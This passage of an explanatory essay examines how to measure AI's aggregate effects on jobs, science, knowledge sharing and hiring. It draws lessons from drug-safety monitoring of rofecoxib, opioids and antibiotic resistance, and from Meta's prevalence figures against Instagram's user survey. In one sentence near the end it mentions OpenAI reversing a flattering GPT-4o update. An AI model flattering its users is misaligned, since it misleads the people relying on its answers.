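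Outages provide more frequent tests. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* that stock trading fell during ChatGPT outages. It fell more for companies that had just been in the news, which is consistent with investors using ChatGPT to digest the news. But outages usually last only hours, so a trader can wait for the service to return. These short outages don't show whether a law firm, for example, could manage without its AI for a month.

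Market shares are easier to find. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. A common index of concentration adds the squares of the percentages, which gives 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770 before counting the smaller companies. American competition authorities treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The shares have probably shifted since, because this market changes quickly.

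Market share doesn't show how hard it would be for customers to switch. Suppose two hospitals buy all their AI from one company and add equally to its market share. One could move to a rival in a day, while the other has built its record-keeping around one model and would need six months. Market share can also hide dependence, because a hospital that buys from five software firms may not know that all five use the same model.

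Nobody seems to have measured how long hospitals, courts or banks could work without their main AI supplier, though doing so would not be difficult. A hospital could switch off its AI in one department for a day and record which tasks stopped.

### Entry-level jobs

The data on employment are much better because payroll records and national surveys go back to before ChatGPT. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

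Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore about 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses. Firms were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

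Brynjolfsson and colleagues say plainly that 19% is not an estimate of AI's effect. The gap depends heavily on the data and on the adjustments:

| Comparison among workers aged 22–25 | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth of occupations and least exposed fifth, November 2022 to June 2026 | 18 points |
| The same, adjusted for how many workers in each occupation have degrees | 9 points |
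| Most and least exposed fifths, 2022 to 2024, ADP payrolls | 13 points |
| Most and least exposed fifths, 2022 to 2024, national survey | 2 points |

Whether to adjust for education depends on why graduates' jobs are doing badly. If the pandemic left recent graduates with weaker skills, the adjustment rightly removes that effect. If AI is replacing knowledge that people learn from textbooks, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The 2-point gap in the national survey is small enough to be chance. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the typical American firm, and their workers are more often in exposed jobs, so the payroll figures may not hold for the whole country.

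The pandemic also complicates the comparison over time. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points. The end of a boom could explain the first 13 points of the fall, but not the other 17. AI is a plausible explanation for the rest because the losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but I would not commit to a particular share.

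AI may also have changed the comparison group, which is a case of interference. Suppose that without AI, 100 young people would work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, but because of AI, ten of the first group take other jobs instead. Exposed jobs then employ 90 people, 18% fewer than the 110 in other jobs, although nobody is out of work and exposed jobs lost only 10%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers moved between more and less exposed occupations, but that check would miss graduates who went straight into a less exposed occupation. In their data, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%.

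In France, as in the United States, who gets hired has changed, but the number of jobs hardly has. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France article from October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts are ending too, and firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total employment.

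Canadian results are harder to reconcile with an AI effect. CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports on a November study by Statistics Canada, which found that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests a general slowdown. An earlier study for the agency, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment had generally grown up to December 2025, whether or not jobs were exposed. It could not separate the effect of AI from those of the recovery after the pandemic, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States. The Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations had become less likely to find work, relative to those from less exposed ones.

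The findings of these studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, partly because the studies measure different things. A country can have fewer openings for young programmers, longer job searches for unemployed translators and rising employment overall. The total effect is still unknown. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from DG Trésor at the French Treasury, attributes this to the short time that has passed and firms' still modest adoption of AI. Both will change, but wider adoption will also leave fewer unexposed firms for comparison.

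Collingridge's dilemma applies to the later effects of reduced junior hiring. A firm that hires 80 trainees a year instead of 100 won't be short of people with ten years' experience until ten years later, when it's too late to have trained the missing 20. If AI can do the senior work by then, the firm will have lost little. Otherwise, the shortage will take another decade to fix. Junior hiring is therefore worth tracking as an early sign of a shortage, though nobody can yet say whether one will happen.

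### Science, shared knowledge and job applications

In science, AI may produce ideas faster than people can test them. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking.

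That seems plausible, and ten researchers and engineers whom Google DeepMind interviewed for *Conjecture Machines* (2026) discussed the same problem. But the survey counts scientists, not hypotheses. If 41 laboratories each added one idea to their backlog and 25 each cleared ten, the total backlog would have shrunk by 209. A backlog can also grow for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the loss of a technician. To help separate these causes, laboratories could count their untested hypotheses every few months, and some could start using a new AI tool later than others so that the two groups can be compared. At present, the main obstacle is that nobody has collected the data.

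Scientific papers are easier to study because they are public. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that scientists who use AI tools have more individual impact, while science as a whole concentrates on fewer topics. These findings may partly reflect who chooses to use AI, since scientists in fashionable fields may be quicker to adopt it. Narrowing also isn't always bad, since the abandoned topics may have been unpromising.

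Stack Overflow, the programmers' forum, provides some of the clearest evidence of an effect on an institution. In *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared activity on Stack Overflow with activity on similar forums in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and on mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to those forums.

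Nobody could repeat that comparison today, because China has strong language models of its own and AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The researchers had an unexposed group because they studied the first six months.

Their result also doesn't show how much knowledge the community lost. They found no significant change in the quality of posts, as judged by other users, so the missing posts were not just the bad ones. But some of the missing questions would have had answers elsewhere on the site. The drop in posts would matter most for new problems that chatbots haven't been trained on, and a count of posts doesn't distinguish those from the rest.

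Before chatbots, a cover letter tailored to the job showed that the applicant had made an effort, but that signal has lost its value. *Making Talk Cheap* (Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, 2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short contracts. Before language models arrived, employers there were willing to pay more for workers who sent tailored applications, but afterwards they were not.

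Galdin and Silbert then used an economic model to simulate a market in which employers can learn nothing about ability from written applications. The most able fifth of workers got hired 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Both percentages depend on the model's assumptions about how employers choose. The evidence that tailored letters lost their premium comes from real hiring decisions, but it is a before-and-after comparison, and other things on the site may also have changed.

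A second study, *Signaling in the Age of AI* by Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye (2025), reduces that doubt. Freelancer.com gave some workers a tool that writes cover letters. Those workers sent better-tailored letters and heard back from employers more often. But the correlation between tailoring and hearing back fell by 51%, and employers gave more weight to past work. That is sensible, but it makes a first contract harder to get. A quality score for the letters would have shown the better tailoring but not the change in how employers judged applicants.

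### Effects that still lack a usable measure

Researchers have measured several aggregate effects of AI, usually where access to it changed suddenly or where good records began before ChatGPT. It is harder to combine the results into an estimate for a whole population.

A combined estimate of how AI companions affect loneliness among young people would need the share who have one and the average effect on those users. Gallup's survey supplies the share, about a third. The effect would have to come from a long trial with a proper control group, which is still missing. Suppose such a trial found that companions raise users' loneliness by an average of 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. If companions affected nobody else, average loneliness among young people would rise by about 0.07 points. A survey as large as Gallup's might just detect that change, but a bad winter or a rise in rents could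 easily cause one of the same size. The average of 0.2 could also mean a tiny change for every user or a rise of 6 points for one user in 30. Following individual users' conversations over time, with their consent, would help to tell those two cases apart.

Researchers don't yet have even initial evidence on some effects. One is how well people make decisions without AI after relying on it for five years. Measuring that requires testing the same people repeatedly and finding others who have not used AI much, which will be harder in 2031 than it is now. Another is how getting explanations of politics or history from the same few models affects millions of people. Surveys can record what people believe, but if nearly everyone uses the same models, there may be no one to compare them with. Older surveys, or surveys from countries where different models are popular, would provide a partial comparison.

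Human influence over government is even harder to measure because it has no agreed unit. Besides the share of public revenue that comes from wages, researchers could track how often officials reject an AI's recommendations. A low rejection rate might mean that officials have stopped checking the recommendations, or that the recommendations are good. To find out which, researchers could include a few deliberately bad recommendations in a training exercise and count how many the officials catch.

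Some of the missing data can't be collected later. If a court didn't record how long its clerks took to draft a judgment in 2022, nobody can time them now. The same will soon be true of whatever courts, schools and laboratories fail to record this year.

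## What did drug-safety monitoring learn about harms that trials miss?

Doctors and regulators began keeping systematic records of drug side effects after the thalidomide disaster. From 1957 a West German company sold thalidomide as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Thousands of their children were born with missing or shortened limbs, and the company withdrew the drug in 1961. Governments responded with stricter tests before approval and with *pharmacovigilance*, the detection and assessment of harms from medicines, especially after approval. Britain launched its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 so that doctors could report suspected side effects.

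### Why trials miss some harms

Trials before approval often follow a few thousand patients for a year or less. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and hardly anyone gets it otherwise. By the rule of three, a trial would need about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. If ten million people take the drug after approval, about 1,000 of them will have liver failure.

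An added risk of the same size is much harder to find when the condition is already common. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference, a trial needs roughly

patient-years per group = 8 × (r₀ + r₁) / (r₁ − r₀)²

where r₀ is the yearly rate of the condition without the drug and r₁ is the rate with it. If a drug doubles the rate of heart attacks from 0.8% to 1.6% a year, 3,000 patient-years in each group are enough. If it raises the rate from 0.80% to 0.81%, which is again one extra case per 10,000 patients, the trial needs about 13 million. Among ten million users, the 1,000 extra heart attacks would disappear among the 80,000 that would have happened anyway.

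Trials can also end before a slow harm appears, and they often exclude the frailest patients. Larger, longer trials with fewer exclusions would solve much of this, but they would still miss harm to people outside the trial, such as a patient's teenage son who takes the leftover painkillers.

### From reports to a signal

The cheapest way to monitor a drug after approval is to collect spontaneous reports, in which a doctor, patient or manufacturer describes a suspected side effect. Regulators then look for drugs with an unusually large share of reports about one kind of event. A common measure, which Britain's medicines regulator uses according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*, is the proportional reporting ratio:

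PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug to the event, b is the number of reports of other events for the same drug, and c and d are the corresponding counts for all other drugs. Suppose 20 of a drug's 1,000 reports concern liver failure, compared with 500 of the 100,000 reports for other drugs. The shares are 2% and 0.5%, so the ratio is 4.

*Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* lists typical conditions for a signal: a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. In the example, the interval runs from about 2.6 to 6.2 and the statistic is about 43, so liver failure qualifies.

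Some analysts also correct for the number of comparisons, as in *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*. A database with 1,000 drugs and 1,000 kinds of event contains a million possible drug-event pairs. If one harmless pair in 1,000 were flagged by chance, the regulator would have about 1,000 false alarms to investigate.

The formula for the ratio has no *exposure denominator*, the number of people who took the drug, so a ratio of 4 does not mean that the drug makes liver failure four times as likely. Twenty reported cases would be one in 500 if 10,000 people took the drug and one in 500,000 if ten million did, but the ratio would be 4 either way. Doctors also report only some of the cases they see. If they report one in 20, the 20 reports represent 400 cases.

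The ratio can change even when the number of liver failures stays the same. Suppose a newspaper article about headaches prompts 3,000 more headache reports for the drug. Liver failure then makes up 20 of 4,000 reports, or 0.5%, and the ratio falls to 1. *Venous Thromboembolism and Bleeding with Temozolomide-, Bevacizumab-, and Nitrosourea-Based Therapy in Glioma* therefore uses similar ratios to generate hypotheses, not to measure absolute risk or establish cause and effect.

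Reports work best for events that are striking and otherwise rare in the people who take the drug. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how the American vaccine-reporting system helped reveal myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Regulators issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosing for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. Doctors are much less likely to suspect a painkiller when a 70-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack, because heart attacks are more common at that age.

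To estimate a risk, researchers need follow-up studies. In a cohort study, they follow people who take the drug and people who don't, and compare how often each group has the event. In a case-control study, they start with people who had the event, find similar people who didn't, and compare what share of each group had taken the drug. In a registry, they enrol people who take a drug, such as pregnant women on an epilepsy medicine, and record what happens to them, so they know the denominator, the number of people being followed, from the start.

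### Rofecoxib: a small risk in a large population

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller for arthritis that was supposed to be easier on the stomach than older drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999. Two randomised trials later provided the main evidence of its effect on the heart:

| | VIGOR | APPROVe |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,076 with rheumatoid arthritis | 2,586 with a history of bowel polyps |
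| Daily dose of rofecoxib | 50 mg | 25 mg |
| Comparison group took | Naproxen, an older painkiller | Placebo |
| Events with rofecoxib | 20 heart attacks in 2,698 patient-years | 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events in 3,059 patient-years |
| Events in the comparison group | 4 in 2,699 patient-years | 26 in 3,327 patient-years |
| Relative risk | 5.0 | 1.9 |

The VIGOR figures are the corrected ones from *Expression of Concern* (2005) by Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial in November 2000. The original article left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group, although at least two of its authors had known about them for more than four months. The omission understated the risk but did not hide it, since the published counts of 17 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group and 4 in the comparison group still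 give a relative risk of 4.25.

The larger problem was that VIGOR had no placebo group, so the difference could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. The article presented the result as a benefit of naproxen. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, combined the available studies and found that naproxen lowered the risk by only about 14%. That effect alone would produce a relative risk of about 1.2 (1/0.86), not the 5 seen in VIGOR. They also pooled the randomised trials of rofecoxib. By the end of 2000, these trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk with rofecoxib was 2.3 (95% interval 1.2 to 4.3).

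According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, the FDA prepared two reports on possible heart problems from rofecoxib in February 2001 but required only precautions on the label. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after the APPROVe trial. Jüni and colleagues concluded that it should have been withdrawn several years earlier.

*Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported that the two groups in APPROVe had similar event rates for the first 18 months. The apparent delay in harm may not be real, because a trial of that size has few events in its first 18 months and could easily miss an early difference. Jüni and colleagues found little evidence that the relative risk depended on how long a trial lasted.

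Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health organisation that treats and insures its members, to identify about 1.4 million people who had taken rofecoxib or a similar painkiller. They found 8,143 cases of serious coronary heart disease in this group, meaning a sudden cardiac death or a heart attack that led to hospital admission. They compared each case with up to four people of the same age, sex and region. The odds of a serious event were 59% higher with rofecoxib than with celecoxib, a rival drug of the same type, and 3.6 times as high at doses above 25 mg a day. The high-dose figure is based on only ten cases among people taking those doses. The events at standard doses came after an average of 113 days of use, which is more evidence against a long delay.

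Graham and colleagues then estimated the harm to the whole country. The general formula is

extra cases = patient-years of use × yearly rate without the drug × (relative risk − 1)

American pharmacies had filled about 107 million rofecoxib prescriptions, 17.6% of them for high doses. Graham and colleagues took relative risks of 5 for high doses and 2 for standard doses from Merck's trials. They assumed that, without the drug, there would be 7.9 to 12.4 cases of serious coronary heart disease per 1,000 people a year. They estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases, which corresponds to about 7.3 million patient-years of use. At the lower rate, high doses account for about 40,600 of the extra cases and standard doses for about 47,500.

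The total depends heavily on the relative risks. In the Kaiser records, the odds ratios compared with people who had stopped taking such painkillers were only 3.0 for high doses and 1.23 for standard doses. With those figures, the same calculation gives about 31,000 to 49,000 extra cases. The standard-dose estimate is compatible with no effect (its interval runs from 0.89 to 1.71). The national total is therefore uncertain by a factor of at least three, although tens of thousands of extra cases remains most likely.

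A single doctor could hardly have noticed the extra heart attacks. If the standard dose doubled the risk, a doctor with 20 patients on the drug would have seen about one extra heart attack every four to six years. Half of the heart attacks among patients on the drug, (2 − 1)/2, would not have occurred without it. This share is called the *attributable fraction*. But the doctor could not have told from an individual patient's heart attack whether the drug had caused it.

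The harm from rofecoxib may have been visible in the total number of heart attacks. *The Tell-Tale Heart* describes a retrospective study of two Boston hospitals, where heart-attack admissions rose to an unusual level eight months after the drug was introduced. The excess disappeared within a month of its withdrawal. Hospital stays for heart attacks were 18.5% higher while both rofecoxib and celecoxib were on the market.

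That rise seems too large for the drugs alone to explain. If they doubled the risk, nearly a fifth of the people at risk of a heart attack would have had to be taking them to explain the rise. The national figures imply that about 1.4 million Americans took rofecoxib at any one time, or a few per cent of older adults. Celecoxib would add to that, but probably not enough. Hospital totals may still be useful as an early warning, even if they give a poor estimate of the size of an effect.

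Two later studies tested how soon medical records would have revealed the danger of rofecoxib. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* found a strong association in European records by the third quarter of 2000. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* found that the association in British records became statistically significant only in the third year. The estimated increase in risk was similar in the second year (48%) and the third (46%), but the estimate had become more precise. Both studies examined a known harm of a known drug, whereas a regulator in 2000 would have had to pick rofecoxib out from the other alarms.

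### Opioids: a rate that travelled too far

In 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They examined the records of 11,882 hospital patients who received at least one narcotic and found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among those with no history of it, or about one in 3,000. The patients took the drugs under supervision, and Porter and Jick did not follow them after they left hospital.

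*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) found 608 later publications that cited the letter, compared with a median of 11 citations for other letters from the same weeks. Of the 608, 72.2% cited it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients who took opioids, and 80.8% did not mention that its patients were in hospital. Citations increased noticeably after Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin in 1995, a long-acting opioid that many people took at home for chronic pain. WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* quotes Jick on the "angst" that the letter's later use caused him.

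The rate may have been accurate for the patients it described, but a few supervised doses in hospital are very different from a year of tablets at home. Suppose one in 3,000 patients becomes addicted in hospital and one in 20 does after a year of use at home (the home figure is invented). Applying the hospital rate to a million people who take the drug at home for a year would predict about 330 addictions instead of 50,000. Multiplying a chatbot's failure rate on one kind of question by all its traffic is the same error.

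Leung and colleagues believe that the citations contributed to the opioid crisis by reassuring doctors. That is plausible, although we can't tell from a count of citations how many prescriptions they led to. Purdue's marketing was another cause. In 2007 the company and three of its executives pleaded guilty to charges that they had misled doctors, patients and regulators about the risk of addiction. More than 183,000 Americans died from prescription opioids between 1999 and 2015.

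Doctors could also explain away the warning signs as *pseudoaddiction*, a term from 1989 for the behavior of patients who seem addicted but supposedly seek drugs because their pain is undertreated. A doctor who accepted this idea could take evidence of harm as a reason to prescribe more. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found 224 articles that discussed the idea and none that tested it empirically.

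Even a good follow-up of patients would have missed much of the damage. If a patient receives 60 tablets after an operation, takes ten and recovers, and a relative becomes addicted after taking the other 50, a study of patients would count the case as a success. Greene and Chambers note that diversion, addiction and overdose deaths all grew in proportion to prescribing. This correlation can't separate the effect of prescribing from other causes, but it does include harm to people who were never prescribed the drug.

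The FDA asked the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, how to take such effects into account. The National Academies responded with *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017). According to Pharmaceutical Executive, its panel advised the FDA to consider families and communities, as well as the chance that the drug will reach illicit markets, when weighing an opioid's benefits and risks. The panel also wanted the FDA to review all opioids already on sale and keep re-evaluating them.

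The FDA had begun to reason this way a month before the report came out. In June 2017 it asked the maker of Opana ER, an opioid tablet, to stop selling the drug because people who injected it had spread HIV and hepatitis C. In 2019 the agency published draft guidance that considered risks to people other than the patient when assessing new opioids. In 2025 it required stronger label warnings about long-term use, after reviewing follow-up studies it had ordered from manufacturers. These changes dealt with part of the problem, but the warnings came three decades after OxyContin was introduced.

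It is hard to tell how many lives the changes have saved, because the epidemic has also changed. *Supporting Patients Prescribed Opioids in the Era of “Fentanyl Free America”* (Krichbaum, Ahmed and Parker, 2026) reports that opioid overdose deaths fell by about half between June 2023 and January 2026. Synthetic opioids, mainly illicit fentanyl, still account for 85% to 90% of those deaths. Rules for approving prescription drugs can have had only a limited effect on these deaths.

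### Antibiotic resistance: a harm that randomisation cancels out

When a patient takes an antibiotic, resistant bacteria multiply while the others die, and the resistant ones can spread to other people. Suppose each course of an antibiotic raises the share of resistant infections in a city by 0.00001 percentage points. A trial with 1,000 treated patients would raise the share by 0.01 points, which nobody would notice, but a million courses would raise it by 10 points.

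A much larger trial would not solve the problem either, because patients in both groups can catch the same resistant bacteria. If researchers randomly assign half of a city's patients to the antibiotic, both groups do worse as resistance spreads, and the difference between them may stay at zero. Researchers can swab patients to see whether the treated ones carry more resistant bacteria, which is useful evidence of how resistance begins. To measure its spread, they have to compare whole hospitals, cities or countries with different levels of antibiotic use.

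Reports of side effects also miss antibiotic resistance. A doctor can report a rash that appears two days after a patient takes an antibiotic, but when a patient has a resistant infection, the doctor can't tell which of a million earlier prescriptions helped to cause it. The patient may never have taken the drug. Laboratories therefore track resistance separately by testing samples of bacteria and publishing the share that survives each antibiotic.

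Similarly, comparing applicants who have a chatbot with those who don't would miss employers' loss of trust in tailored cover letters, because both groups face the same sceptical employers.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A drug trial measures what happens to people, while a refusal rate measures only what a model writes. Weidinger and colleagues cite a review which found that, up to December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI covered how people interact with the system. Most AI safety statistics are therefore closer to a laboratory test on cells than to a drug trial like VIGOR, and we should expect them to miss more harms.

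AI models also change much faster than drugs. A rofecoxib tablet contained the same molecule in 2004 as in 1999, whereas Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September. A three-year trial like APPROVe would outlast many versions of a model. The version may not matter much for effects such as loss of skill, so researchers could study chatbots as a class. But this can hide differences between models, just as rofecoxib and celecoxib belonged to the same class but had different risks in the Kaiser records.

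Dose is also harder to define for AI than for a drug. Twenty-five milligrams of rofecoxib is roughly the same exposure for everyone who takes it, but an hour with a chatbot might be help with a tax return or a conversation with a simulated girlfriend. Drugs also have unplanned uses, but Weidinger and colleagues point out that developers deliberately make generative AI open-ended, which makes it hard to decide what to measure. A study of "AI use" would probably average over so many activities that the result would mean little. A study of teenagers who talk to an AI companion every day would have a much clearer exposure.

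Doctors mostly agree on what a heart attack is, and in the Kaiser study blood tests confirmed 87% of those that led to hospital admission. There is no such agreement about whether a pupil who can no longer write a first draft without a chatbot has been harmed. For misinformation, Weidinger and colleagues suggest measuring several things separately: whether an answer is accurate, whether people believe it and how it spreads. This approach seems right for other effects too, though someone still has to choose what to measure. An agreed list of measures would also make user reports easier to combine. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026), Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no public scheme in mainstream use that combines such reports for an AI system.

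Researchers could easily find comparison groups for rofecoxib, since fewer than 27,000 of the 1.4 million people in the Kaiser study took it. As AI use approaches 100% in some professions, researchers may be able to compare only users of one model with users of another. VIGOR shows the risk of having no untreated group. If two chatbots erode a skill equally, comparing their users will show no difference, and if one does less damage, it may look beneficial.

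In some ways AI is easier to monitor and correct than a drug. A company can withdraw a model in a day, and OpenAI reversed its flattering GPT-4o update in about a week. AI companies also have better records of exposure, since OpenAI and Anthropic can count every message. Drug regulators have to infer exposure from prescriptions, and Graham and colleagues found that some patients with 25 mg tablets took two at a time, while others with 50 mg tablets took half of one.

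The companies lack data on outcomes. Kaiser Permanente had its members' prescriptions and hospital admissions in the same system, so Graham and colleagues could link the drug to heart attacks. An AI company knows that someone used its chatbot for three hours a day, but not whether that person later lost a job, failed an exam or was admitted to hospital. Schools, employers and health services have those records but usually don't know who used the chatbot. Researchers could combine the two sets of records with people's consent, although many people would have good reasons to refuse.

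## What did social media's low violation rates leave out?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has collected data on people's experiences as well as on individual posts. It publishes a safety rate called prevalence, with latest headline figures between about 0.1% and 0.2%. In 2021 it also surveyed a large random sample of Instagram users about their past week, and about 13% of those aged 13 to 15 reported receiving unwanted sexual advances. Five years later, a judge in New Mexico ruled that the published rates did not adequately disclose the risks to young users.

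### How Meta computes prevalence

*Prevalence* is the estimated share of content views on a platform that are views of rule-breaking content. Meta takes a sample of views, reviewers label the content, and the company computes

prevalence = sampled views of rule-breaking content / all sampled views

If 100 of 100,000 sampled views show forbidden nudity, its prevalence is 0.10%. Counting views makes more sense than counting posts, because a forbidden video that a million people watch does more damage than one that Meta removes before anyone sees it. A random sample also includes posts that no user reported and no filter flagged, so prevalence can include failures that a count of removed posts leaves out.

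According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10% to 0.11% at the end of 2025. Meta credits language models, which it used to close gaps in enforcement. Violent and graphic content rose by about a third on Facebook, to 0.20% to 0.21% of views, and by about half on Instagram, to 0.14% to 0.15%. Meta attributes these increases to real-world events, which is plausible because people post more footage of violence during a war. Prevalence can therefore rise even if moderation is as good as before.

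Measured prevalence can also change when reviewers label content differently. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, the prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% in one quarter to 0.09–0.11% in the next. Meta attributes this apparent rise to better reviewer training and procedures, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. AI safety benchmarks have the same weakness, since a new grader can change a model's score. Meta also said in March that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence, so some of the later fall in nudity on Facebook may come from the new method.

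Meta's rate of mistaken removals depends heavily on the denominator. Its "enforcement precision" on Facebook was about 91% in mid-2026, which implies that about 9% of its enforcement decisions were wrong. In March, it had said wrongful removals were less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Both figures can be true because Meta removes only a small share of posts. But people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, so 0.1% would be hundreds of millions of mistakes.

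### What Instagram's users reported

Arturo Bejar led Facebook's work on protecting users from 2009 to 2015. He returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram because his teenage daughter and her friends kept receiving sexual advances and abuse there. He and his colleagues developed a survey known inside the company as BEEF (*Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, given to a US Senate subcommittee, 2023).

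News reports differ on what BEEF stands for and how many people took part. The Record's *Meta whistleblower testimony adds fuel to push for online kids safety bill* expands the name as "Bad Emotional Experience Feedback". The correct name is the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, which appears in the company's own 2021 slides, made a court exhibit in January 2024 (Instagram, 2024).

The survey's size is less certain. The Record printed it as "238,00" users, presumably meaning 238,000, while *Meta's highest executives neglected to help prevent sexual harassment of children* (Tsuji, 2025) gives 270,000 responses. The text of the slides has no total. The survey asked each person about only five of 22 issues, chosen at random, so roughly 55,000 to 60,000 people would have been asked about sexual advances, and only some of them were aged 13 to 15.

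The survey ran from 27 June to 8 July 2021. For each issue, people could answer that it had happened in the last seven days, had happened earlier, or had not happened. Anyone who reported one or more recent problems got follow-up questions about one of them, such as where on Instagram it had happened and whether they knew the other person.

The 13% figure corrects an earlier one. In October 2021 Bejar wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted advances in the past week. Bejar (2023) explains in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* that the researchers had calculated this share only among users who reported some bad experience. According to the slides, 54.1% of that age group reported one, so the share of the whole age group is 13.2% (54.1% of 24.4%). The same correction lowers the share who reported being bullied from 21.8%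 to about 12%.

Bejar's email also said that 51% of users had had a "bad or harmful experience" in the past week. This number needs more care than the 13%, because it would include anyone whose only complaint was seeing too many adverts, the app freezing or too few people seeing their posts. But nobody answered questions about all 22 issues, so the share who had at least one of them must have been higher than 51%.

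According to Bejar, only 1% of people with a bad experience reported the content, and 2% of those reports led to its removal. Out of a million users, 510,000 would have had a bad experience, 5,100 would have reported it and about 100 would have had something taken down. The low reporting rate partly reflects the breadth of the survey, which included problems a moderator can't remove, such as a frozen app. Even so, judging Instagram by its users' reports would have missed most of what the survey found.

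### Why prevalence and the survey can both be right

Much of the gap comes from counting views in one case and people in the other. As with chatbot failures, a low rate can still affect many people. If 0.1% of views are of posts that break the rules, and those views are spread evenly, about half of the teenagers who look at 100 posts a day will see at least one such post in a week.

A thousand teenagers who each view 700 posts a week have 700,000 views between them. If 130 of the teenagers (13%) each receive one unwanted sexual message that week, and every such message counts as a rule-breaking view, the messages add only about 0.02 percentage points to prevalence.

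In practice, most of those messages would not count toward prevalence, which covers posts and other shared content. In the survey, 68.6% of people who had received unwanted advances said it had happened in private messages. Removing every forbidden post from a platform's feeds would not affect those messages.

Many unwelcome experiences also break no rule. When Bejar's daughter, then 16, posted a video about cars, someone commented "Get back to the kitchen." The comment upset her, but Bejar told Zuckerberg that it was far from violating the company's policies. When Bejar first worked at Facebook, well over 90% of the problems people reported did not technically violate those policies. In half of the cases that teenagers rated most intense, the content looked harmless to outsiders.

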